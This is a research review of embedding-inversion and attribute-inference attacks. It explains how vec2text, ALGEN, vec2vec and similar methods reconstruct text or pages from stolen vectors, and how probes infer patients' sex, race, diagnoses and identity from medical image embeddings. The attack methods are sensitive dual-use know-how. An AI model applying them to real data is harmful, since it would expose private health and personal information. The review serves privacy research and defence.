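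The attacker must also be able to query the right encoder during the attack. A company that runs a private encoder on its own machines would deny an outsider both the training pairs and the feedback. But most companies use one of a few popular encoders, so Morris and colleagues consider it realistic to assume the attacker has this access. Elaasar and Lopes ran vec2text against current commercial encoders, but they caution that their texts and settings differ too much for their figures to test the 92%.

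Text length is the hardest limit to interpret. Morris and colleagues didn't go beyond 128 tokens, although many encoders accept thousands. A trained model can also fail on texts that are too short for it. The Amsterdam researchers had no access to the ada-002 inversion model trained on 32-token texts, so they used the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 61% for the unreleased model. Someone who tested only the released model on short messages might wrongly conclude that ada-002 protects them.

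*ctELM* (Ondov, Chang et al., 2026) tested vec2text on clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. With the published GTR-base model, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reconstructed and original abstracts was 0.70. Further training on such abstracts raised this to 0.77. Splitting each abstract into its sections, embedding these separately and joining the reconstructions gave 0.82 without further training. A clinic that splits its documents into short passages before embedding them for retrieval-augmented generation could therefore make them easier to reconstruct.

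Ondov and colleagues also built their own model, which feeds the vector to the language model Llama 3.1. It reached similarity scores of up to 0.87 from a single vector per abstract. Similarity suited their goal of building a tool for exploring trial data, but it doesn't show whether a reconstruction has the right drug or dose.

Recovery was still improving when Morris and colleagues stopped at 50 rounds and eight drafts, so a longer search might also recover more of a long text.

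### Redrawing a page from a thousand vectors

Some newer systems store many vectors per document. *ColPali* (2024) introduced a retriever that embeds an image of each page as many vectors, without first extracting the text. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) attacks systems in which each vector covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Its main target, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, stores about 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers for an average page, or roughly 397,000 numbers, compared with 1,536 for a passage embedded with text-embedding-3-small.

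To score a page, the retriever takes each vector qᵢ of the query, finds the page vector dⱼ that matches it best, and adds up the results:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ.

Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker has stolen only the vectors, for instance from a hosted database that keeps the page images elsewhere. The attacker also has a set of public encoders, one of which produced the vectors, and can use them to embed public documents.

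The attacker first identifies the encoder. They rule out encoders that produce the wrong number of vectors or vectors of the wrong length, embed 2,000 public pages with each remaining encoder, and pick the one whose vectors are most similar to the stolen ones. With 13 candidates and a single stolen page, this identified the right encoder in all 26,000 trials. The attacker then works out the page's shape. The vectors are stored row by row, and a patch tends to resemble the one directly below it, so similar vectors recur at an interval equal to the page's width in patches. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.

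An image generator then draws the page. It resembles a text-to-image model but takes the stolen vectors as input instead of a written prompt. It starts from random noise and refines the image in 50 steps. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 683,000 public pages. They chose a generator because a model trained to predict the page directly would average all the letters that fit the vectors, which would blur the text.

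Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 pages from eight fields, including finance, pharmaceuticals and human resources, and used text-recognition software to read the redrawn pages. These contained 47% of the original words and 45% of what they call sensitive tokens, meaning numbers, acronyms and capitalised words. This category is crude because it includes any word of three or more letters that begins a sentence. In one statistical table, which they picked as an example, 59 of 60 numbers were correct.

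A generator could score above zero by producing a typical page, so Liu and colleagues ran two controls. Without the vectors, the generator recovered 0.1% of the words. Returning the most similar training page recovered 23% of the words and 15% of the sensitive tokens, because pages of the same kind share vocabulary.

They also used each redrawn page as a search query against all 19,252 pages in the collection. The original came first 98.4% of the time, and 97.7% of the time when a different encoder did the matching. An attacker who already has a document doesn't need redrawn pages to check whether it is in the database, since embedding the document again would produce the same vectors. The matching score measures how faithful the redrawn pages are, including details that the text-recognition software missed. Three quarters of the pages from which the software read less than a tenth of the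 words were still matched to their source.

### Merging and shuffling the vectors

Liu and colleagues tested two low-overhead protections. Pooling merges similar vectors, and companies already use it to save space. Shuffling stores each page's vectors in random order, which doesn't reduce search quality because the scoring formula doesn't depend on order.

| What the attacker has | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
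|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in their original order | 47% | 45% | 98.4% |
| Pooled to a third | 8% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled to a ninth | 8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23% | 21% | 93.5% |
| Most similar training page | 23% | 15% | 19.9% |

The encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, so a vector contains some information about where its patch was. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict each vector's row and column. An attacker can make the training data by running the public encoder on public pages, which gives the vectors in their true order, so no labelling is needed. The model took less than an hour to train and placed vectors within about two rows and five columns of their true positions on average. These predictions were accurate enough to identify 93.5% of the pages.

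It was less useful for reading them. Word recovery only matched that of the most similar training page, although recovery of sensitive tokens was 6.6 points higher. Whole lines often appeared at the wrong height. A shuffled index therefore reveals much more about which document it came from than about the exact text.

Pooling resisted this attack and kept at least 97.8% of search quality. However, Liu and colleagues didn't try to recover the positions of pooled vectors, the step that defeated shuffling, and they regard the security of pooled indexes as an open question.

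The attack's success also depended heavily on the encoder. Against another retriever, ColQwen3.5-4.5B, the redrawn pages ranked their source first 70.2% of the time but contained only 8% of its words, fewer than the most similar training page did. Restoring the order of shuffled vectors raised the matching rate only from 0.6% to 11.2%. Liu and colleagues couldn't say which property of that encoder made it leak less, and both retrievers come from the same family of models. Their figures for the main target are probably too low, because they had barely tuned the attack and a smaller training set happened to raise word recovery from 47% to 55%.

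The attacker has no sure way to tell which words in a redrawn page are real. When Liu and colleagues drew the same page twice from different random noise, the two versions agreed mainly on text from the original. Keeping only the text that recurs across several drawings might therefore separate recovered words from invented ones, but Liu and colleagues haven't tried it.

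## Experiments that recover text with little data or no training

Vec2text needs millions of pairs of texts and vectors for training, and thousands of queries for every vector it attacks. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that avoid these requirements, but they usually reconstruct the text less accurately.

Many of these experiments use ROUGE-L to score their reconstructions. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. If an attacker reconstructed Maria Keller's message as "Maria Keller, began sertraline for depression in May and sleep poorly", 8 of the 11 words would match the original in order, so the score would be 8/11, or 73 on a scale of 100.

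| Attack | Access to the victim's encoder | Paired data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack (2024) | None | 8,000 leaked pairs | ROUGE-L of 22 on Wikipedia text, against 14 for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone |
| ALGEN (2025) | None, if the pairs leaked | 1,000 pairs | ROUGE-L of 41 on web text embedded by OpenAI models |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Queries throughout | None | F1 of 50 to 60 on the words of 32-token passages |
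| Zero2Text (2026) | About 2,180 queries per vector | None | ROUGE-L of 19 to 26 on web passages |
| Masked diffusion (2026) | Queries to make training data, none during the attack | 2 million pairs per encoder | 13% of 32-token texts recovered word for word |
| vec2vec (2025) | None | None, but at least about 50,000 unpaired vectors | Some information about up to 80% of emails, according to a language model |

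The studies used different texts and encoders, so the last column doesn't rank the attacks.

### Leaked pairs without queries

An intruder might copy a few thousand texts with their vectors but be unable to query the encoder, for instance because the company runs it privately. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack for this case that builds a substitute for the encoder.

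1. The attacker takes a public encoder and adds a linear layer that converts its vectors to the length of the stolen ones.
2. They train this layer on the leaked pairs until the substitute gives each text nearly the same vector as the real encoder did. A second objective makes the similarity between any two texts match as well.
3. They embed public text with the substitute and train a decoder like GEIA's on these pairs and the leaked ones.
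4. During training, another network tries to tell substitute vectors from real ones, and the attacker adjusts the substitute to fool it. Otherwise the decoder might learn quirks that only the substitute's vectors have.

Huang and colleagues tested this attack on three encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. With 8,000 leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, its similarity score was about 77% of that of an attacker who could embed the public text with the real encoder. With 16,000 pairs, it matched that attacker's score. The choice of public encoder had little effect on the results.

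They also attacked the first sentences of intensive-care notes from the MIMIC-III database, using 4,000 leaked pairs and casual chat as the public text. The attack recovered 99% of patients' ages, compared with 8% for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone, and 79% of diseases, compared with 19%. The substitute added little for patients' sex, which the attack recovered 99% of the time and the simpler decoder 95%.

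These clinical results look surprisingly good next to the scores on other texts. In all three published examples, the reconstruction matches the note except for one or two words replaced by near-synonyms, such as "past" for "history". Huang and colleagues had enlarged their small training set by having a language model reword texts under a two-word constraint. If reworded test notes ended up in the training set, the decoder could have memorised them. A repeat of the experiment should check for this.

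### Fitting a linear map with a thousand pairs

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) replaces the trained substitute with a single matrix. The attacker trains one decoder on 150,000 public texts, using vectors from their own encoder, and can reuse it against any victim. For each new victim, they need only a matrix that converts the victim's vectors into their own, which they fit on a few texts with known vectors from both encoders. If they can query the victim's encoder, they can create these pairs themselves and don't need leaked ones.

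This example illustrates the fitting with two invented encoders that each return only two numbers. The attacker has three leaked texts with their vectors and has embedded the same texts with their own encoder.

| Leaked text | Victim's vector | Attacker's vector |
|---|---|---|
| I need more metformin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The March invoice is overdue | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| The March invoice leaves out my metformin | (1, 1) | (−1, 1.3) |

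The map multiplies the first number of a victim's vector by the first row of W and the second number by the second row, then adds the results. The first two texts alone would give the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which amounts to a quarter turn. But that map sends the third text to (−1, 1), and the attacker's encoder puts it at (−1, 1.3). Least squares chooses the W that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the rows of V are the victim's vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's, the solution is

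W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.

Here VᵀV has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and VᵀA has the rows (−1, 2.3) and (−2, 1.3), so W has the rows (0, 1.1) and (−1, 0.1). Each of the three texts now lands 0.1 away from its target, and the squared errors total 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the quarter turn. To attack a stolen vector (0.6, 0.8), the attacker computes 0.6 × (0, 1.1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0.1) = (−0.8, 0.74) and passes the result to the decoder.

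Attackers often have fewer pairs than the vectors have dimensions. With 1,000 pairs and vectors of 1,536 numbers, for example, many maps fit every pair exactly, and the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The usual remedy is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives the map with the smallest sum of squared entries.

On web text, the attack achieved ROUGE-L scores of 38 to 46 across six encoders using 1,000 pairs, including 41 for both OpenAI models. Random vectors scored 7, and vec2text trained on the same 1,000 pairs scored at most 17. The decoder reached only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which needed no map, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack.

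Chen and colleagues also state that a single leaked pair is enough for a partially successful attack, because ROUGE-L then reaches about 10. This seems too strong, since random vectors score 7. With one pair, the formula turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same attacker vector, which gives the decoder almost no information about the individual text. Thirty pairs were enough for a score above 20.

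The pairs need to resemble the target texts. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted ALGEN's map on 1,000 general web texts, then attacked search-engine passages and medical articles and got a ROUGE-L of only 14 to 16. The clinic's intruder would therefore do better with a thousand leaked patient messages than with a thousand web pages.

### Queries without pairs

If an attacker can query the encoder, they can also search for the text directly. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, which uses a language model to propose texts and the stolen vector to choose among them.

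The search starts from the prompt "tell me a story". The attacker extends each of up to 30 partial texts with the language model's 30 most likely next tokens. They embed the resulting texts, up to 900 in total, keep the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stolen one, and move on to the next token. They then repeat the search with a prompt asking for a sentence similar to the best result. A correction model takes the attempts so far as input and predicts the original text, and its prediction becomes the starting point for another round.

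Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on attempts to recover 400 passages from vectors of the encoder Contriever. The same model also worked on three other encoders. On 32-token passages from the search collection MS MARCO, the attack reached F1 scores of 50 to 60 on all four encoders and took about 90 seconds per passage on one graphics processor.

Zhang and colleagues describe ZSInvert as needing many fewer queries than vec2text, but the comparison depends on how many vectors the attacker wants to invert. With 900 candidates per token, a 32-token search takes about 29,000 embeddings per vector, and nine rounds take about 260,000. Vec2text takes five million embeddings for training and 3,200 per vector, so it needs fewer in total than the nine-round search once the attacker has about 20 vectors to invert. The count matters less if the attacker can run a public encoder on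 their own machine.

Zero2Text reduces the number of queries by combining such a search with a linear map. For each new token, a language model proposes candidates, and the attacker embeds them with a public encoder on their own computer. They send only some of the candidates to the victim's API, and fewer with each token. They use the returned vectors to fit a map from their own vector space to the victim's, estimate the vectors of the candidates they didn't send, and keep the ten best texts. Then they refit the map with the next batch of answers. If E holds the attacker's vectors and Ẽ the victim's vectors for the same candidates, the map is

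W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ.

This is ridge regression. The term λI, with λ set to 0.1, keeps the entries of W small and guarantees that the inverse exists even in the early rounds, when there are few pairs. Each candidate's total score combines the language model's score with the estimated similarity to the target, and similarity gets more weight as the map's predictions improve.

Attacking one vector took 2,180 queries on average. ROUGE-L was 19 to 26 on the search passages and 17 to 26 on the medical articles, so the unfamiliar subject lowered scores only slightly. For a text describing BACnet, a building automation protocol, the reconstruction had the right name and purpose but mostly different wording.

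Kim and colleagues limited the competing methods to 1,000 training queries, fewer than Zero2Text uses to invert a single vector. The comparison is fair for an attacker who wants one unusual document, but not for one who wants a whole database, because inverting about 2,300 vectors with Zero2Text takes as many queries as collecting vec2text's five million training pairs.

### Queries only in advance

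Querying the API during an attack is also risky for the attacker, because the provider could notice thousands of strange requests or close the account. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trains a model beforehand so that the attack itself needs no queries. The model starts with 32 masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, predicting every position at once. In one variant, it masks its lowest-confidence predictions and tries them again. The stolen vector steers the predictions by scaling and shifting the values inside each layer.

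The attacker still needs the encoder for training, because Xiao trains a separate diffusion model for each encoder on two million texts and their vectors. Unlike GEIA, which generates text from left to right, this model can revise an early word based on a later one.

Xiao reports a token accuracy of 81% for the best of three encoders. This figure comes from the training curve, and the finished texts look much worse. During training, the model may be given part of the true text around the words it has to predict, which would make the task easier. The best exact-match rate was 13%. For an input sentence on how artificial intelligence has transformed society, the output for one encoder began "The revolution of artificial society is a new technology". German, French and Japanese versions produced loose English paraphrases.

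### Vectors alone

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an attack on embeddings that requires neither queries to the encoder nor texts paired with their vectors. The attacker has a collection of vectors from an unknown encoder, knows that the inputs were English text, and has a different encoder to experiment with.

The vec2vec attack relies on encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Two encoders may give a message about chest pain different numbers, yet both place it nearer to another message about chest pain than to an invoice. Other researchers had proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that large models converge on the same arrangement. Jha and colleagues further conjecture that one can learn to translate between two such models without any matching pairs.

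*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gives the simplest illustration of how this could work. Suppose the stolen vectors form three clusters, P, Q and R. The similarity between P and Q is 0.7, between Q and R 0.3, and between P and R 0.2. The attacker embeds their own texts and finds clusters for heart complaints, mental health and billing. The similarity between heart complaints and mental health is 0.7, between mental health and billing 0.3, and between heart complaints and billing 0.2. Only one matching fits, so the attacker can tell that Q is the mental health cluster without reading any of the messages.

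Dar's method matches 20 or 30 clusters in this way, many times over. It then pairs each vector with the average of its likeliest counterparts in the other space and fits a rotation between the two sets, and it repeats the pairing and fitting until the map settles. Vec2vec instead trains a neural network that translates in both directions through a shared intermediate space. The training has several goals:

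- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones. Separate networks try to tell them apart, both in the intermediate space and in the output.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started, and one mapped only into the intermediate space and back should too.
- The similarities between vectors should stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on one million Wikipedia-based passages per encoder, with no passages shared between encoders. To test it, they translated vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors came from the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of vectors, depending on the encoders. The successes among GTE, E5 and Stella are weak evidence for the method, because all three encoders started from BERT and their vectors matched 99% to 100% of the time without any translation. Between encoders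 with different origins, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but vec2vec still reached 82% to 100%. Dropping any one of the similarity goal, the return-trip goal or the test in the intermediate space reduced one of these results from 91% to zero.

Dar reached 96% to 100% on the same encoders with 60,000 questions, including 8,192 for testing. This took under ten minutes on an ordinary CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. A linear map is enough, which also helps explain why ALGEN works with so few pairs.

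### What an attacker can learn from translated vectors

Once the vectors have been translated into the space of the attacker's own encoder, the attacker can embed a list of labels with that encoder and find the label closest to each vector. This step needs no training. Jha and colleagues tried it on tweets with 19 possible topics, and the closest topic was correct for 24% to 38% of the translated vectors. Vectors produced directly by the attacker's encoder did no better, at 24% to 34%, so the translation lost little and the labelling method limited the accuracy.

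Medical records were harder. Jha and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten closest matches among 2,673 disease descriptions was correct. For encoders with different origins, vec2vec succeeded on 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with genuine vectors. For encoders descended from BERT, skipping the translation worked better in all six cases. So far, the method would give an attacker a weak hint about a patient's illness, much less than someone who could query the encoder would learn from the same vectors.

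They also ran ZSInvert's search on the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pair of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the emails. The search reconstructed an email about an expense report awaiting approval as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement.

Some small databases would have too few vectors for the attack to work. In one test, Jha and colleagues fixed the number of vectors from the attacker's encoder at one million and varied the number from the victim's.

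| Vectors from the victim's encoder | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Dar's method did well with about 26,000 vectors per side, so the threshold isn't fixed. Training is also unreliable. When the encoders had different origins, only 3 of 15 vec2vec runs reached 80% within the allotted time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but a real attacker has no correct matches to check against and would have to judge success another way, perhaps by whether the reconstructions make sense.

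The experiments also gave the attacker well-matched data. In Dar's tests and in vec2vec's training, both sets of vectors came from the same collection of questions and answers. Even the translators that Jha and colleagues applied to medical records had trained on the victim encoder's vectors for Wikipedia passages. Someone who stole only a clinic's vectors would have to align patient messages with whatever text they could find, and the two collections might not share the clusters that Dar's matching depends on. Choosing public text about health could make the collections more similar.

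### Gist and wording

Exact match, BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 compare the wording of the original and the reconstruction, though F1 ignores word order. The cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings and a language model's judgment of whether the reconstruction leaks information are meant to capture meaning.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, F1, which measures word overlap, did not always track cosine similarity or leakage. When their correction model rewrote ZSInvert's attempts to reconstruct text from GTR vectors, F1 rose from 32 to 54 while cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. On the Enron emails, the encoder with the lowest F1 (22) had the highest leakage as judged by GPT-4 (92%). One reconstruction from that encoder was ungrammatical but kept the references to St. Lucie, the printing and the picture that was making money.

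Both gist scores can overstate how much a reconstruction reveals. Cosine similarity depends on the encoder, and some encoders give high values to unrelated texts. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, a baseline method produced vectors with an average similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones but almost never identified the right text. The judge's criterion was whether the reconstruction leaked "any information", so a reconstruction that showed only that an email was about office business might have counted. A figure like 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a reconstruction of a different email would also count.

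Some attackers need only the gist. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) applied the same alignment idea to pictures. Descriptive tags leaked as long as an aligned vector landed among similar images, even if it missed the right one. An employer who wants to know whether anyone in a set of messages is being treated for depression can learn that from "a patient began antidepressants in spring." To learn that the patient is Maria Keller, the employer needs her name from the vector or from another source.

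Attacks that use more data still recover exact wording much better. Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47% of short health-related instructions word for word, but only 24.5% of general ones. Zero2Text's reconstructions from the same encoder had BLEU scores, counting only two-word runs, of 17 and 18 on its two collections.

Sometimes an attacker can get the exact wording without generating any text. *SHARD* (2026) describes an attack that uses some known pairs to align protected vectors, then looks up the nearest vectors in a reference collection of public or previously leaked documents. If a private document is also in that collection, the search returns the exact paragraph. This could expose which published guideline or contract template a company has stored, but it wouldn't recover a message that exists only in the clinic's database.

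## Experiments that infer demographics, health and identity

An attacker who holds the vector of a chest X-ray may want to know whether the patient has heart failure, what race she is, or which other scans are hers. Pan and colleagues trained classifiers to infer individual facts from text vectors, and the same approach works on images. Most of the recent experiments of this kind use medical images, because hospitals have released large collections labeled with each patient's sex, age and sometimes race.

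### How a probe works

Researchers measure this leakage with a probe, a small classifier that takes an embedding as its input. They freeze the encoder, which means they leave its weights alone, and train only the classifier. For a yes-or-no attribute the usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector e by a learned weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a probability:

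P(attribute | e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b))).

Suppose an encoder returns three numbers per X-ray, and a probe for sex has weights w = (4, −2, 1) and bias b = −1. For an X-ray with the vector (0.5, 0.25, 0.3), the weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.8, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.69 that the patient is a woman. An attacker can fit the weights on public X-rays of patients whose sex is on record.

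The probe must be tested on patients who aren't in its training data. If one X-ray of a woman is used for training and another for testing, the probe can classify the second correctly by identifying her.

A high score shows that a simple classifier trained on labelled examples can recover the attribute from the vector. It doesn't show that the vector reveals more than the permitted diagnosis does, since an attacker may be able to infer the attribute equally well from the diagnosis. It also doesn't show that a diagnostic model built on the vectors relies on the attribute. The signal may even come from the equipment. If a hospital images its frailest patients with a portable machine, a probe for age may be detecting the type of machine, and it would then fail at a hospital that has only one type.

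### Sex, age and race from chest X-rays

An early warning came from *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders had only black-box access to the model it examined, which Google researchers developed, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*. Glocker and colleagues embedded X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection, and checked whether the embeddings of men and women, or of patients of different races, were spread differently along the three directions of greatest variation. They found differences in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease classifier. These comparisons show that the groups' embeddings differ, but not how often an attacker would guess one patient's sex correctly.

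*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with a probe trained to infer demographics from the embeddings of CheXzero. This encoder had learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without demographic labels. The comparison used 480 X-rays from MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital, with equal numbers from each sex, age and race group. The probe, a logistic regression, reached an AUROC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, labelled the same images. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

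The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it trained on labelled examples while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The result still matters for a hospital that wants to release embeddings, since a radiologist who inspects the images before release can't tell by eye what can be inferred from the embeddings.

In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) embedded X-rays from MIMIC and CheXpert with two encoders. They trained classifiers on the embeddings to predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance, with no patient in both the training and test data. They then ranked the numbers in the vector by how much each contributed to the prediction, deleted up to half of them, starting with the most informative, and retrained. The AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Information about sex is spread redundantly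 over the whole vector, so a hospital can't remove it by deleting a few of the numbers.

Embeddings from a general-purpose image encoder can reveal nearly as much about patients' demographics as those from an encoder trained on chest X-rays. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) probed three encoders on 15,000 CheXpert patients. RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays including CheXpert, gave an AUROC of 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for race. DINOv2, built for ordinary photographs, gave 0.98, 0.85 and 0.76. BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and their captions, scored lower than DINOv2, at 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68.

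### CT scans and tissue slides

Embeddings of other kinds of medical image also reveal demographic information. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) used embeddings of three-dimensional chest scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.998 and race with an AUROC of 0.878. Their age estimates were off by 3.8 years, but this is less impressive than it looks because the trial enrolled people between 55 and 74, so always guessing the average age would also be only a few years off.

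Classifiers can predict a patient's sex from stained tissue slides, though this is less expected than predicting it from a lung scan, which shows the whole chest. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) used a foundation model to represent 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs, and trained classifiers that combine evidence from many parts of a slide into one prediction. The average AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race, with large differences between organs.

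| Study | Images | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, one encoder | 0.92 | 0.94 (aged 18 to 40) | 0.78 (Black) |
| Askari and Golnari | Chest X-rays, three encoders | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chest CT scans | 0.998 | off by 3.8 years | 0.878 |
| *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* | Tissue slides, average over organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |

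All figures except the CT age error are AUROCs. The studies grouped age and race differently, so small differences between rows mean little. However, race is harder to predict than sex in every row.

### Anatomy, equipment or diagnosis

A probe that relies on the scanner rather than the patient is useless to an attacker at another hospital. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara et al., 2026) tests how much each contributes by splitting brain scans into a representation of the anatomy and a representation of the contrast, meaning the differences in brightness that depend on how the machine took the image. It then trains models to predict age, sex and race from each part and from the full images. The anatomical part kept most of the predictive power on three data sets, while the contrast part kept a weaker signal that didn't carry over from one site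 to another. Earlier work on chest X-rays had attributed a larger share of the predictive power to the equipment.

A probe could also predict sex by detecting an illness that is more common among women at a hospital. To rule this out, *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding such hidden cues, compares patients with the same diagnosis. On CheXpert, an average of 6.6 of its 13 detection methods still flagged sex in these matched groups. Three of the methods flag everything, and an average of 3.6 of the other 10 flagged sex, which is moderate evidence at best. The tissue study similarly grouped slides by diagnosis during training, and it could still predict sex from stomach tissue with an AUROC of 0.865 and race from skin with 0.728. So some of the leakage seems to be conditional leakage in the sense of He and colleagues. However, neither study computed that paper's within-group AUROC for a task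 label that a hospital had agreed to share.

### Diagnoses and insurance

Patients' illnesses are often more private than their sex. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) linked 230,697 MIMIC X-rays of 60,518 patients to hospital records and probed for 20 diagnoses as well as age, sex, race and body mass index. Its main analysis used six encoders that hadn't trained on MIMIC, and left out CheXzero, which had. The probes predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.942 for sex and an average of 0.83 for whether a patient was Black or white.

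Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, and radiologists look for both. A hospital that shares vectors for detecting enlarged hearts has therefore already permitted part of this inference. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much of the 0.774 an attacker could reach by imputation from the permitted findings. They also counted a patient as having a condition if the hospital's code for it appeared on any admission, so some diagnoses came after the X-ray. A vector may hint at an illness that no doctor had recorded when the patient was scanned, but this study can't separate those cases from the rest.

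Models can also predict a patient's insurance type from X-rays, even though it isn't an anatomical trait. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2026), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues did this by training models directly on X-rays without visible disease. They suspect that the networks pick up traces of the clinic, its equipment or the route by which patients reach care. Santos and colleagues showed that insurance type can also be predicted from embeddings. Because insurance type is a rough guide to income in the United States, an attacker could use such a probe to learn about a patient's finances from traces that a radiologist would not think to remove from the image.

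### Reading an attribute and using it

Researchers in medical AI worry about demographic encoding mainly because it might bias diagnoses. Kim and colleagues tested that link. For each attribute, they did the following:

1. They fitted a linear model that predicts each number in the vector from the attribute.
2. They subtracted these predictions, which removes the part of the vector that varies in a straight line with the attribute.
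3. They retrained a classifier for a finding such as fluid in the lungs on what was left.
4. They recorded how far its AUROC fell, and called this the dependence on the attribute.

Removing sex, the easiest attribute to read, lowered performance by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, and removing heart failure lowered it by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The drop was larger for attributes more strongly associated with the finding among the hospital's patients, and this association explained about half of the variation. How easily a probe could read the attribute explained very little.

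Showing that a pneumonia classifier makes no use of race doesn't rule out a privacy risk, because anyone who trains a probe on the vectors behind the classifier could still predict race. Even after the subtraction in step 2, a small neural network predicted race from the remaining numbers with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

### Matching two scans of one brain

An attacker can link embeddings of the same person without labeled data. Suppose a memory clinic scans a patient's brain and releases only the embedding, filed under a study number. Three years later, a hospital scans her brain again and records her name. A hospital employee could run the same public encoder on the new scan and look for the closest released embedding. If the match is correct, the employee learns that she was a patient at the memory clinic, along with anything the clinic published with her embedding.

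In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) simulated this attacker, who has the released vectors, the public encoder and some scans of their own. They used five encoders and two collections that none of the encoders had been trained on. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scan sessions each over several years. MIRIAD has 69 people with up to nine visits, some only two weeks apart. Both include people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers treated each scan's vector in turn as the stolen one, and the attack succeeded if the most similar vector among all the other scans came from the same person.

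They measured the similarity of two vectors z and z′ as

s = 1 / (1 + Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|)),

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the vectors. Each difference counts in proportion to the size of the numbers involved. If the stolen vector is (2, 1), then (2, 3) and (6, 1) are equally similar to it. The first is off by 2 out of 4 and the second by 4 out of 8, so both score 1/1.5, or 0.67.

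The second attack predicted sex with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The test used people who weren't in the training data and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of women and the share of men classified correctly.

| Encoder | Right person ranked first, OASIS-2 | Right person ranked first, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
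| AnatCL | 92% | 99% | 68% | 69% |
| DINO-ViT | 82% | 97% | 79% | 87% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66% | 97% | 70% | 78% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Random guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

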